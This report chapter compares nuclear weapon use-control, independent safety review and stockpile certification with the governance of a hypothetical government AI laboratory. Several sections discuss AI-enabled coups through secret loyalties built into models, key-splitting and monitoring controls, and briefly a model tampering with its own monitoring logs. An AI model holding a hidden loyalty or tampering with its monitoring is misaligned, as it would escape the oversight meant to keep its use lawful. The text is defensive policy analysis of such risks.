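Blair (2015) responded by citing the Air Force's own manuals. In the 1973 edition, the code switches in the launch centre are normally set to 00000000. The launch checklist included a step for turning an enable switch but none for entering a code. In 1977 Strategic Air Command, which ran the missiles, installed new panels that required a code from outside the launch centre. According to its declassified history, the command wanted to let one of the two crew members sleep on duty. To do so safely, it had to remove the enable code from the launch centre, ending the centre's "independent launch capability".

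Blair has the stronger argument. The Air Force's own history shows that before 1977 the crews already had everything they needed to enable the missiles, though perhaps the Air Force didn't count a row of zeros as a real code. The crew members restrained each other, because both had to take part in a launch. Today the National Security Agency and US Strategic Command supply the codes, according to Air Force Global Strike Command, and each crew member must still cast a "launch vote".

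### What a code cannot judge

A permissive action link (PAL) checks whether an order carries the right code, not whether the order is wise, legal or sane. In the United States, the President alone has the authority to order the use of nuclear weapons, so PALs can stop a rogue colonel from using one but do not protect against a reckless order from the President.

At a hearing of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee (2017), Senator Ben Cardin said constituents increasingly asked whether the President could order a nuclear attack "without any controls". Robert Kehler, a retired general who had led Strategic Command, told the senators that officers would refuse an illegal order. This offers some protection, but it depends on a few people judging within minutes whether an order is legal. Gibbons notes that some other nuclear-armed countries require more than one person to make the decision,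 and that members of Congress have proposed limits on a President's power to use nuclear weapons first.

Gibbons compares the President with the heads of frontier AI companies, who also individually make decisions that could eventually harm millions of people. She acknowledges the important difference that a launch order does the damage directly, within about half an hour, whereas a released model does harm only when other people misuse it. The company head therefore has less control over the outcome than the President and, if the company publishes the weights, cannot reverse the decision.

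Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar worry about the opposite case, in which leaders keep a powerful model to themselves. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), they start from the fact that even dictators need soldiers and officials to carry out their orders. AI could remove that check in three ways:

- A leader could replace those people with AI systems that obey only the leader.
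- The head of an AI project could build in a secret loyalty, which each generation of models would then pass on to the next.
- A few people could have sole access to abilities such as hacking, weapons design and political strategy.

The argument depends on AI that surpasses the best human experts in these fields, and the first two routes also require institutions such as armies to adopt it widely. Davidson and colleagues concede that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards on the way to a coup. They think safeguards are still worthwhile because some are hard for one person to remove and leaders may never consider a coup if no clear opportunity arises.

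This is an argument against the reference laboratory copying nuclear use control too closely. A perfect lock on a model gives whoever holds the code sole control of it. The United States accepts that risk with nuclear weapons partly because a President may have only minutes to respond to an attack. Very few decisions about an AI model are that urgent, so a single code-holder would bring most of the danger with little of the benefit. Davidson and colleagues go further and would avoid a single centralised AI project unless it is necessary to reduce other risks.

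### What the laboratory could lock

| Locked object | What a valid code would allow | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Decrypting the model on one approved machine | A decrypted copy stays unlocked for good |
| Computing hardware | Running any large model on those chips | A thief can use other chips |
| One dangerous ability, such as writing attack software | Use of that ability by a named team | Whoever controls the machine may be able to remove the filter |

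A limit on wrong guesses would not protect a stolen file of encrypted weights. A warhead's lock can jam after too many wrong codes, leaving the thief with no other lock to try, but someone who steals an encrypted file can copy it and test codes on any number of computers. At a trillion guesses a second, a six-digit code would be found within a millionth of a second, while searching every possible key of 128 random binary digits would take about ten billion billion years. The laboratory should therefore rely on long keys and treat a limit on guesses as extra protection. Encryption also stops protecting the weights once the model runs, because the computer has to decrypt them to use them.

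Researchers have shown more interest in controlling hardware. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works and found that several compare advanced chips to uranium and plutonium, because chips are physical objects that few companies can make. She also reports two limits to the comparison: chips are harder to detect because they aren't radioactive, and the release of trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel. The second limit is more serious for the laboratory because someone who steals weights has the finished product, while someone who steals uranium still has to build a bomb.

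To lock a single ability, the laboratory would put a filter between the model and its users and lift it only for approved teams. This would work reasonably well on the laboratory's own servers. An agency that held the weights on its own machines could run the model without the filter, so the laboratory should hand over a copy only if it would trust the agency with everything the model can do.

The laboratory's model also takes too many actions to authorize each one with a code. A crew might enter a warhead's code once, if ever, while the laboratory's copies of the model take 100 million actions a day. If 30 agencies each needed a new code every hour, the laboratory would issue 720 codes a day, each covering an average of about 139,000 actions. Such a code can show that the health agency still has permission to use the model that hour, but not that any particular action is proper. The laboratory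 would have to reserve single-use codes for destructive actions on live systems and check other actions through monitoring and records.

A laboratory could use Wiesner's objectives to decide what these locks are for. Two-person approval already provides much of the protection against a lone employee, and the laboratory could demonstrate legal control with hourly codes and good records. Codes from outside an agency would also restrain it if it wanted to exceed its authority during a crisis. None of these locks would stop a foreign government that had already taken a decrypted copy from using it.

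### Who would hold the keys

Splitting the key among several holders could avoid both a single point of control and a single point of failure. Cryptographers can divide a key into three shares so that any two unlock the model and one alone is useless. The contractor, the agency using the model and the federal overseer might each hold a share.

Suppose each holder is unreachable once in 100 requests and wrongly agrees once in 100, independently of the others (invented figures).

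| Arrangement | Blocks a proper request | Allows an improper one |
|---|---|---|
| One holder | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Two holders, both needed | 1 in 50 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Three holders, any two needed | 1 in 3,400 | 1 in 3,400 |

The three-way split does better than a single holder on both "always" and "never". It also partly answers Lemnitzer's objection, because losing one headquarters would not disable the model.

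The figures assume that the shareholders act independently, which is doubtful here. An agency head and a federal overseer both work for the President, who may be able to dismiss them, and the contractor depends on the government for its income. For the most dangerous abilities, at least one necessary share should belong to someone outside the executive branch, such as an officer whom Congress appoints. This would be slower, and a President might challenge it in court as interference with executive power. But without it, a President who cared enough about the result could in effect control all three shares.

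The laboratory should also expect a workaround like the eight zeros. An engineer woken at night because a model's permission has expired will be tempted to store a permanent one in the start-up program. The written policy would still require an outside code, so nobody reading it would notice the change. The overseer could check for this by withholding a code, without warning, from a copy that isn't doing urgent work and seeing whether it starts anyway.

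The permission system should be separate from the safety systems, as at Sandia. When an agency gets emergency access to the model's hacking abilities, monitoring should stay on, and the people who issue the codes should have no power to switch it off. Otherwise the agency would be giving up a safeguard for readiness, as in the F-4 arrangement.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Codes settle who may use a model, but in 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic fought over what the Pentagon could use one for. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises the court's account. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, whose department now calls itself the Department of War, demanded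 that the company accept all lawful uses. Anthropic refused. In March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk, and the department ordered that it be removed within 180 days.

On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the decision by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny reports that the majority found "ample support" for the department's conclusion that national security would be at risk if it or its contractors kept Claude in the department's information systems. In August a federal court in California had ruled against a parallel designation under a different law, finding that it was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech.

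Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse thinks a rehearing is likely, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

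Nuclear practice supports the Pentagon on one point, since Sandia designs the locks but does not choose the targets, and few people would want Honeywell to be able to veto a President's orders. But a warhead has a single use, which the public and Congress have debated for 80 years, while a general-purpose model has thousands, many of them covered by little law or outdated law. "Any lawful use" could therefore allow many uses that legislators have never considered.

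Government ownership would end this kind of dispute but would not settle the question behind it. The reference laboratory's contractor would work on a government-owned model under terms the government writes, so it could not insist on limits as Anthropic did. That would remove an unelected company's veto, but also one of the few outside checks on how the executive branch uses AI. Congress would have to replace that check by writing the prohibited uses into the law that sets up the laboratory. Since no code can detect a user's intent, an inspector with access to the usage records could then look for violations.

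Government ownership would also leave open who controls changes to the model. Each update could change how an agency's copy behaves, either by mistake or through the kind of secret loyalty that Davidson and colleagues describe. An agency should be able to test each new version and keep the old one until it is satisfied. The laboratory also needs to be able to withdraw a version that turns out to be dangerous. These powers will conflict when an agency is relying on a model that the laboratory wants to withdraw, so the two should agree in advance who decides and how quickly.

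### Sharing locks with a rival

A country also benefits when its rivals control their weapons well. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described the new locks in a public speech intended partly for the Soviet Union. An unauthorised Soviet launch would have been a disaster for the United States too, and describing the basic idea revealed little about American warheads.

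The political scientist Jeffrey Ding examined when such sharing works by comparing cases in which the United States did and did not manage to help Moscow and Beijing with nuclear safety. In Hatz's summary, the results depended largely on how complex the technology was and how much the two sides trusted each other. Transferring complex safety technology requires close technical cooperation, and each side risks revealing sensitive information when explaining how its devices work. For example, engineers teaching a rival to build a lock that resists bypass might have to discuss how their own weapons are wired.

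Ding applies this to proposals for "permissive action links for AI". The simple parts should be easy to share. A laboratory could publish the advice to encrypt weights, split the keys and test whether a model will start without permission, and a rival could follow it without further help. A lock built into a chip is much closer to Ding's difficult cases. To show that it works, engineers might have to reveal the chip's design and the attacks they know of, and a rival could use that information to steal the weights the lock protects. Governments that want to share such hardware in a crisis would need engineers who had already worked together for years.

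Sharing could also backfire. Hatz describes a model of technology races by Stafford and colleagues in which investing in safety can increase the overall risk, because it encourages competitors to deploy immature systems sooner. A government that trusted its new locks might let an AI model run military networks when it would otherwise have kept the model in the laboratory. The locks would keep outsiders from using the model but wouldn't prevent the model's own mistakes.

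## Reviewing safety independently of the people who build

Engineers who have spent years on a safeguard are poor judges of whether it works, because they tend to test for failures they have already thought of. The weapons programme therefore has other people look for flaws, through several layers of review that differ mainly in how independent the reviewers are of whoever needs the work finished.

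### Two departments, two judgements

The Departments of Defense and Energy must each judge a weapon's surety independently. In 1983 their secretaries signed an agreement confirming that both departments must protect public health and safety. The Department of Defense describes this agreement as the basis for "dual-agency judgment". Even if the Air Force is satisfied that a bomb is safe, the Department of Energy must still judge for itself, as the Air Force must when a laboratory assures it that the bomb is safe.

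In the military, nuclear weapon system safety groups study a warhead together with the aircraft or missile that carries it and the procedures its crew follows, both before the system enters service and periodically afterwards. The Department of Energy reviews hands-on work at its own sites, such as assembling a warhead or taking it apart. This work is dangerous because, as the Department of Energy (2001) points out, a nuclear explosive has to contain high explosive and fissile material together.

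The two departments have different interests, which helps. The armed forces have to keep the weapon on their bases, while NNSA has to deliver it on time and within budget, so each has some reason to look for faults that the other would prefer to overlook. But both secretaries work for the President, so White House pressure to hurry can affect both at once.

### One safety study from start to finish

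The Pantex Plant in Texas assembles and dismantles US warheads. Before the plant can start using a new procedure to dismantle one type of warhead, NNSA's *Nuclear Explosive Safety Evaluation Processes* (2017) requires a nuclear explosive safety study of the work.

A project team first compiles the evidence in a single indexed file. It covers the warhead's circuits and explosives, the tools, the written procedures, and every accident the team can think of that might cause a nuclear detonation or a violent reaction in the high explosive. It also includes the findings of earlier studies and the status of any repairs. Each contributing organisation must certify in writing that its part is accurate and complete, so someone is answerable for every omission.

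The head of NNSA's Nuclear Explosive Safety Division appoints the review group's chair, who must be a federal employee. The chair selects the other members from their organisations' nominees, including at least one each from Los Alamos, Livermore, Sandia and the Pantex contractor. Two senior technical advisers, preferably from outside the nuclear explosive safety community, join them to raise more basic questions.

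Members of the group may not be currently responsible for designing, producing or testing the weapon or operation under study, and they may not have helped prepare the file. They must be willing to challenge NNSA's managers and "to take unpopular stands when warranted". A new member normally needs a technical degree, five years of relevant experience and two evaluations as a trainee.

The group reads the file, attends briefings and watches a demonstration of the procedure. A member might ask what would happen if a technician dropped a tool at a certain step, then trace the answer through the drawings. The group judges qualitatively whether the safeguards meet the department's standards and does not calculate a probability. The chair must promptly tell NNSA's managers about any urgent problem.

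Members then write and sign a report. Under the Department of Energy's *Approval Process For Ness Reports* (2004), an earlier version of the rules, they sign for themselves, not for their employers. Anyone who dissents can add a minority opinion. A Livermore physicist can therefore object in writing to a procedure that Livermore's managers support.

The group cannot enforce its findings. The NNSA official who manages the stockpile takes a position on them and on any minority opinions, and can order corrective work. That official has delivery dates to meet, so NNSA limits what the official can do alone. The chief of defense nuclear safety must agree to any decision not to convene a panel to review a finding, and another senior official, the Central Technical Authority, must agree to any exemption from the rules.

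A study of an ongoing operation is valid for ten years. Usually three to seven years after the study, a group returns to watch the actual work. If the next full study has not begun within ten years or finished within eleven, the operation must stop unless the stockpile official grants an extension. This rule is probably the best feature of the process, because delay hurts the people who want the work to continue.

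Its main weakness is that every voting member, though independent of the project, works for NNSA or one of its contractors.

### Laboratories that check each other

Los Alamos and Livermore can each understand the other's warheads in detail, which very few outsiders can. Livermore opened in 1952 largely because Edward Teller and others thought Los Alamos was working too slowly on the hydrogen bomb. Competition was meant to speed up the work, but it also gave the government a second expert opinion. Today the two laboratories review each other's weapons in the annual assessment of the stockpile.

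A rival laboratory has the skill and the motive to find mistakes. In the mid-1980s Livermore was testing an X-ray laser powered by a nuclear explosion, a prominent part of President Reagan's missile-defence programme. Physicists at Los Alamos, Livermore's rival, found that an instrument was making the laser look brighter than it was. A review panel without weapons physicists would have struggled to find the fault, and Livermore had little incentive to look for it.

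However, the two laboratories share a customer, a history and much of their test data, so they may both accept an assumption that a newcomer would question. Both would also lose funding if Congress lost confidence in the stockpile.

### A government that oversaw itself

In 1954 Congress made the Atomic Energy Commission, which also ran the weapons complex, responsible for both promoting and regulating civilian nuclear power. In the mid-1960s the commission updated a 1957 study of how bad a reactor accident could be, and the new estimates were worse. It did not publish the update, which reached the public only in 1973. An agency that only regulated would have had much less reason to withhold it.

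Congress voted in 1974 to split the Atomic Energy Commission, effective January 1975. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensed civilian reactors, while a separate agency, which soon became part of the Department of Energy, took over research and the weapons complex. The reform therefore changed little at the weapons plants. The law still describes the Secretary of Energy as both "operator and regulator" of defence nuclear facilities.

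Rocky Flats, a plant near Denver that made plutonium pits from 1952, shows what can go wrong under this arrangement. After a fire in 1969, Colorado scientists took their own soil samples and found plutonium beyond the fence. The commission then acknowledged that much of it came from drums of waste that had leaked outdoors for years. Secrecy was justified for the design of a pit, but it also kept neighbours from learning about the plutonium in their soil.

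The Department of Energy argued that federal hazardous-waste law didn't apply to its weapons plants, until a court rejected the argument in 1984. On 6 June 1989, agents from the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency raided one of those plants, Rocky Flats. They got in by telling managers they wanted to discuss a terrorist threat. Rockwell International, the contractor that ran the plant, pleaded guilty to ten environmental crimes in 1992 and paid $18.5 million. Prosecutors charged nobody at the Department of Energy, which had supervised Rockwell.

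Other sites had problems like those at Rocky Flats. The Arms Control Association's *Virtual Briefing* (2026) links a Cold War policy of shielding production from independent oversight with serious harm to workers, communities and the environment across the weapons complex. The association campaigns on these issues, but its account fits the record at Rocky Flats.

### A safety board with one member

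Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) in September 1988 to give the weapons complex an outside reviewer. The President nominates its five members, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to one party. The board can investigate and make recommendations, which the Secretary of Energy must respond to but may reject. It oversees the safety of the facilities, including work on warheads at Pantex, but not warhead design.

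Only one of the five seats on the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board is filled. Shetty (2025) reported in *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk* that the board had been down to two members since January 2025 and that the acting chairman's term ended that October. That left Patricia Lee alone on a board that needs three members for a quorum. A law for fiscal year 2020 stops most members from serving past the end of their terms, according to *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. The Spokesman-Review reported that after a year without a quorum, the board would lose its power to issue formal recommendations, which the Secretary of Energy must answer.

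The board is also losing access to information. In July, DNFSB (2026) told Congress that its access problems were the most significant in its history. It counted eight explicit denials in six months, including denial of access to a regular call on which NNSA's sites discuss safety problems. NNSA also refused to provide the technical reviews behind permanent exemptions from basic nuclear safety rules for two Pantex projects. In *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access*, Neugeboren (2026) reported in November that the board faced similar restrictions at the Nevada site, where it had lost access to schedules of very hazardous work.

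One interrupted review concerns the electrical testers that Pantex technicians connect to nuclear explosives. A faulty tester could send stray energy into a warhead. NNSA staff met the board's reviewers twice early in 2026, then paused their cooperation on 11 March while they considered whether the board had jurisdiction. By July they had not answered.

In a memo of 10 March, the department described the board as an advisory body with no authority over "the safety of atomic weapons" and told field offices to withhold draft standards and refer doubtful requests to headquarters. The board attached the memo to a letter of complaint to the Secretary (DNFSB, 2026). It replies that the law entitles it to whatever access it "considers necessary", including information about weapons. Congress strengthened the board's access in the fiscal 2020 law, after the department tried similar restrictions in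 2018.

The board has the better legal argument. The memo cites the sentence that excludes weapon safety from the board's functions but omits the next one, which gives the board access to the weapons information it needs for its work. The department is right that the board cannot direct operations, but reading documents is not directing operations. In *Overview of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2026), Sosson, who had co-signed the memo seven weeks earlier, traces the board's creation to concern about how well the department was protecting workers and the public.

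The strongest case for keeping reviewers out is that people need to speak freely. NNSA made this case in 2019, when it excluded the board's staff from the deliberations of safety study groups. DNFSB's *DOE Order 140.1* (2019) answered that staff cannot analyse a decision independently if they only hear other people's accounts of it. Observers probably do make some people more cautious, but members already sign their findings, so an observer who keeps the discussion confidential should add little pressure.

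### When builder, customer and regulator are one government

The reference laboratory's overseer and customers would be federal agencies that answer to the same President, and they would have less reason to check each other than the Departments of Defense and Energy do. An unsafe bomb endangers the airmen who store it, but if the hacking capabilities of an intelligence agency's model leak, the victims may be hospitals and companies with no connection to the laboratory. The agencies would therefore push harder for a model that always works than for one that never does harm.

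Outsiders would also have trouble finding problems for themselves. The Colorado scientists needed only soil from outside the fence, but if a model tampers with its monitoring inside a closed cluster, the evidence is in logs that the laboratory controls. Reviewers would need a legal right to see those logs.

The safety study would transfer well as a first layer of review. A group could examine a certified file of evidence before each large training run and before the model gains important new permissions, then sign a report with any dissents attached. Ten years would be far too long for this approval to last, so it should expire when the laboratory retrains the model. A laboratory that retrained monthly would need several groups working in rotation.

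For the outer layer, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, proposes a board with much more power than the DNFSB. The paper imagines a single US government project to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at all cognitive work. Congress would give a civilian board of technical experts the authority to stop the project at four checkpoints:

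- before pretraining
- after pretraining and before post-training
- before internal deployment
- before the model gets more access to systems, data or computing power.

At each checkpoint, the technical teams would present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the next step is safe enough. The project could go ahead only if a supermajority of the board agreed. An internal audit team, possibly under a special inspector general, would support the board by checking whether staff follow the safety rules and whether the rules work. A risk monitoring team would also support the board, by estimating the probability of catastrophe at each checkpoint. This team would not manage the risk, so that the wish to proceed would not bias its estimates.

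The checkpoints come early enough to matter, since three of the four precede any use of the model. The probabilities are less convincing. Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that nobody has a well-established way to forecast AI catastrophes, so the figures could be as unsupportable as the estimates Stevens complained about at Sandia. Hastings-Woodhouse says that complete safety cases for much more advanced models are not yet possible, and concludes that the project would probably have to pause. A President who had created the project to beat a rival country would be under great pressure to weaken the board rather than pause.

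Hastings-Woodhouse takes the DNFSB as a model for appointing members. Its current troubles suggest some additions to the law.

| What happened to the DNFSB | Rule for an AI board |
|---|---|
| Terms ended and seats stayed empty | Members serve until the Senate confirms a successor, and a checkpoint stays closed without a quorum |
| Officials refused or ignored requests | A checkpoint stays closed while a request about it is overdue |
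| Officials disputed the board's jurisdiction | The board keeps its access until a court decides |
| Officials withheld draft safety rules | No new rule takes effect until the board has had time to comment |

An empty seat on an advisory board causes the government almost no trouble and may even be convenient. Under these rules, if a project needed four of five votes to pass a checkpoint, two empty seats would stop it, and the White House would have a strong reason to fill them. It might fill them with loyalists, so Senate confirmation and limits on party membership would still matter. The board would also need a fast procedure for emergencies, or a vacancy could prevent an urgent repair.

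### How outsiders review AI now

The US government already reviews AI models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Department of Commerce. The center began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute and made its first testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests it as one source of board members. For the reference laboratory, the center would have the advantage of belonging to a different department from the one that owns the weapons laboratories, though both departments are part of the same administration.

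The UK AI Security Institute also has the advantage of answering to another government. On 1 December 2026 it reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The test had no active defenders, the models' safeguards were off, and a setup error gave them extra access. The institute said the result supported OpenAI's own "Critical" rating of the models' hacking ability. The reference laboratory could use a foreign reviewer too, but its government would have to trust an ally with some of its most dangerous secrets.

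The Federation of American Scientists objects that Executive Order 14409 has the same body set the standards and verify that they are met. A body that wrote a test has a reason to overlook the test's flaws, and will tend to read a doubtful result in the test's favour. If the jobs were separated, two bodies would compete for the few people in government who can evaluate a frontier model. The reference laboratory should still separate the jobs, even if the verifier starts out small.

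METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, examined the company's rate of progress rather than a single finished model. Using internal data, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR also found that Anthropic's August risk report had understated this acceleration, so the independent review corrected the company's account of its own risk.

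Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. The public therefore has to take METR's word for much of the result. METR was still in a better position than the DNFSB is in Nevada, because it saw the evidence before Anthropic redacted it for publication, whereas NNSA blacks out passages before the board's staff can read them. The reference laboratory will have good reasons to keep some evidence from the public, but none that justify keeping it from a reviewer with the right clearance.

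Three proposals in Congress would strengthen such reviews by creating a regulator in the Department of Commerce that could block dangerous models, according to the newsletter Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). None is law. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The reference laboratory would use its model internally before releasing it, so that approval would come too late.

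The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Evaluators on site could notice things a written report would leave out, such as an unfinished repair or a worried engineer. They might also come to see the staff as colleagues. To prevent this, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission limits how long its resident inspectors stay at one power plant, and an AI regulator could do the same. At a government laboratory, the evaluators should report to the board rather than to the agency that runs the project.

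### Would a second government laboratory help?

Unlike a board or a resident evaluator, a second laboratory could offer hundreds of people who train frontier models themselves. They would know which results are suspiciously good and which tests are easy to game. They could also examine the weights directly, as Los Alamos can examine the physics of a Livermore warhead.

But the rivalry could easily turn into a race. Suppose each laboratory needs 12 weeks to review a new model, and agencies adopt whichever model arrives first. A laboratory that cuts its review to 8 weeks wins by a month, and its rival has a reason to cut to 7 next time. The government set up Livermore to speed up weapons work, so we shouldn't assume that a second AI laboratory would make people more careful. Two laboratories would also split a small pool of experts and give thieves two places to steal from.

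The government could avoid most of this by giving the second laboratory a different job. The second laboratory would train smaller models to keep its skills current, have full access to the first laboratory's weights, and try to break each model before the board votes. Its budget would not depend on whether or when a model passed. Some staff would have to move between the two laboratories every few years, because people who never train a frontier model would soon fall behind those who do. They should not review a model they helped build, a rule the safety study groups already follow.

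A reviewing laboratory might exaggerate the faults it found to prove its worth. The board could guard against this by asking the builders to reproduce each fault. The reviewer would also cost less than a second full competitor, but it would still be expensive because testing a frontier model thoroughly takes a great deal of computing power. If the government could not afford both a reviewer and a second competitor, one laboratory with a well-funded reviewer would be safer than two that compete to finish first.

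## Certifying a system that cannot be fully tested

Independent reviewers still need evidence. Until 1992, the weapons laboratories could get the most direct kind by exploding a warhead under the Nevada desert. Since then, they have not been allowed to run such tests, but they have had to decide every year whether the weapons would still work.

### The last test and what replaced it

The United States conducted its last nuclear test, Divider, at the Nevada Test Site on 23 September 1992. Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designed the device, counts the test as the country's 1,030th. The more common total of 1,054 includes 24 tests held jointly with Britain. Only a few of all these tests checked an old warhead taken from storage. Most helped designers develop new weapons, so the end of testing limited new designs more than it weakened confidence in existing ones.

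In August 1995 President Clinton announced that the United States would negotiate a complete ban on nuclear tests, with conditions. One condition was a science programme to keep confidence in the stockpile high. Another was that the country might leave the treaty if the secretaries of Defense and Energy could no longer certify a warhead type they considered critical (Shalles, *The Annual Assessment Reporting Process*, 2020). The United States signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, but the Senate has not approved it. The treaty now has 188 signatures but is not in force, because nine states that must ratify it have not done so (Daryl Kimball, Arms Control Association, *The CTBT at 30*, 2026).

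Stockpile stewardship, the programme that replaced nuclear testing, begins with technicians dismantling a few warheads of each type every year and sending the parts to laboratories. Military crews fly others with instruments in place of the nuclear parts. For many years the usual sample was 11 warheads of each type a year. If one warhead in ten has a defect, the probability that a two-year sample of 22 includes a defective one is 1 − 0.9²², or about 90%. For a defect in one warhead in 100, the probability is only about 20%.

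Subcritical experiments test how plutonium behaves under shock. ExchangeMonitor's *Morning Briefing* (2025) describes how chemical explosives in a confined space compress an amount of plutonium too small to sustain a chain reaction. The experiment reproduces the first moments of a weapon's operation but stops before the nuclear explosion.

Researchers study later stages at the National Ignition Facility in Livermore, where 192 laser beams heat and compress a capsule of hydrogen a few millimetres wide until some of the hydrogen fuses. In December 2022, for the first time anywhere, a capsule released more energy than the lasers had delivered to it. In April, NNSA (2026) approved an upgrade that will raise the laser energy and allow experiments closer to weapon conditions.

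Simulation connects these partial experiments. Designers model the whole explosion on a supercomputer and compare the results with records of the old tests. The physics in the model is incomplete, and the National Academies' *Use of the QMU Methodology*, from a 2009 review for Congress, describes four "knobs", numbers that designers adjust until the simulation matches past tests. According to the review, these knobs represent the largest gap in scientific understanding of a nuclear explosion. A simulation tuned this way is most believable for weapons that closely resemble the tested ones.

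For the same reason, engineers who refurbish a warhead try to keep it close to the tested design. Even an exact copy can be difficult to make. In the 2000s NNSA tried to resume making Fogbank, a secret material used in the W76 warhead. GAO reported in 2009 that NNSA had kept few records of the process and that most of the people who knew it had left. The new batches did not behave like the old ones. Los Alamos engineers eventually discovered that the material depended on an impurity in the original ingredients. Nobody had known this, and the modern process was removing the impurity.

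### From the laboratory to the President

Once a year the laboratories make a judgement based on all this evidence. Shalles describes how Los Alamos does this. One example is the W88, a submarine-missile warhead that Los Alamos designed.

In January NNSA sends the laboratory its instructions and a list of deadlines. In February the director appoints a red team of experts from all three laboratories to challenge the assessment. Between March and July, programme managers at Los Alamos and Sandia write three drafts of a report on the warhead's safety, reliability and performance. The report brings together what inspectors, test crews and modellers have already found, and lists every change to the weapon. It contains no new experiments or calculations.

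Meanwhile a team at Livermore independently assesses the W88. The U.S. Code's *Annual assessments and reports to the President and Congress* entitles such a team to all the inspection and underground test data, and requires it to do its own calculations and pursue its own experiments. The Livermore team and the red team brief the Los Alamos director in August. By 30 September the director signs a letter to the secretaries of Energy and Defense and the chair of the Nuclear Weapons Council.

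The law fixes much of what the letter must cover:

- whether an underground test is necessary, and why nothing else would do
- which tests might be useful without being necessary
- whether the scientific tools are good enough to support the judgement
- what the challengers found
- anything that made it harder to reach an accurate judgement.

The directors of Livermore and Sandia also write letters, as does the head of Strategic Command, who takes advice from retired weapons experts. The two secretaries must pass every letter to the President "without change" by 1 February, though they may attach comments. The President must send them all to Congress by 15 March. If the President misses that deadline, the directors and the head of Strategic Command must brief the congressional defence committees by the end of the month.

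The process makes it hard for a political appointee to soften a director's letter that reports problems, and it gives Congress a person to question. It does less to make the letters frank, because a director who wrote that stewardship could no longer support a warhead would be admitting that the laboratory's main programme had failed. No assessment cycle has yet led to a nuclear test, probably because none was needed, but outsiders cannot read the classified evidence and have to take that largely on trust.

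### Margins and uncertainties

In 2001 the laboratories began to use a common method for these judgements, called quantification of margins and uncertainties (QMU). Designers divide the explosion into stages and identify what each stage must deliver for the next to work. They then compare the weapon's margin, meaning how far it is from failing, with the uncertainty in that margin.

Suppose a component needs to deliver 5 units and designers expect it to deliver 8. The margin, M, is 8 − 5 = 3. The component might fall short of 8 by as much as 0.9, and the true requirement might exceed 5 by as much as 0.6. The total uncertainty, U, is 0.9 + 0.6 = 1.5, so the ratio M/U is 3/1.5 = 2. In the worst credible case, the component would still deliver 7.1 units when 5.6 are needed. If the ratio were 1, the component would only just meet the requirement in that case.

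The ratio is useful for tracking a weapon as it ages. Suppose the 8 units are tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen that boosts the explosion and sits in a replaceable bottle. Half of any amount of tritium decays in 12.3 years, so after about 3.7 years only 6.5 units would remain. The margin would have fallen to 1.5 and the ratio to 1, so engineers would have to replace the bottle before then. The National Academies list this kind of decision among the method's best uses.

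Their review supported QMU overall but found that much of the uncertainty figure rested on judgement. The laboratories had not settled what the figure meant, so some uncertainties might stand for one standard deviation (a common measure of spread) and others for two. Assuming errors follow a bell curve, the chance that the component in the example really falls short is about one in 44 if 1.5 is one standard deviation and about one in 32,000 if it is two, though the ratio is 2 in both cases.

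Designers mostly estimated uncertainty by varying a simulation's inputs and seeing how much the results changed. This can't reveal errors caused by physics that the simulation leaves out. Comparing the simulation with experiments can, but only for experiments that have been done. Experts have to judge whether a new problem is similar enough to the old ones, and the reviewers expected this to remain true for the foreseeable future. A designer who was 30 at the time of Divider, the last US nuclear test, is now 64. A senior manager at Sandia told the reviewers that quantifying uncertainty was "a goal at this point, not a reality" (National Academies' *Evaluation of QMU Methodology*).

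The review also distinguished two situations that the same percentage can describe. In one, a tenth of the warheads are faulty, so firing two gives a 99% chance that at least one works. In the other, designers are 90% sure that the design works, but if they are wrong, every warhead will fail, so firing a second doesn't help. More or better-made warheads would address the first problem, but the second requires better science.

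### How long plutonium lasts

Plutonium posed a problem of the second kind, since all the pits might age in the same way and no one could wait a century to find out. Only about 0.14% of the main type of plutonium decays in 50 years, but each decay knocks thousands of neighbouring atoms out of place and leaves a helium atom behind. Engineers worried that the metal would slowly swell or change strength as a result.

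The laboratories sped up plutonium aging by adding plutonium-238, which decays about 275 times as fast as plutonium-239. If one atom in 20 is plutonium-238, the sample decays nearly 15 times as fast as normal, so four years in storage produce almost 60 years' worth of decay.

In 2006 JASON, a group of independent scientists that advises the government and had earlier reviewed QMU, assessed the results. It concluded that most types of pit would last at least 100 years as far as plutonium ageing was concerned, and that there were clear remedies for the others. NNSA had been planning on 45 to 60 years. In 2019, however, JASON found that research on ageing had not been given enough priority in the intervening decade, and recommended that the country resume making pits as quickly as possible while that research continued.

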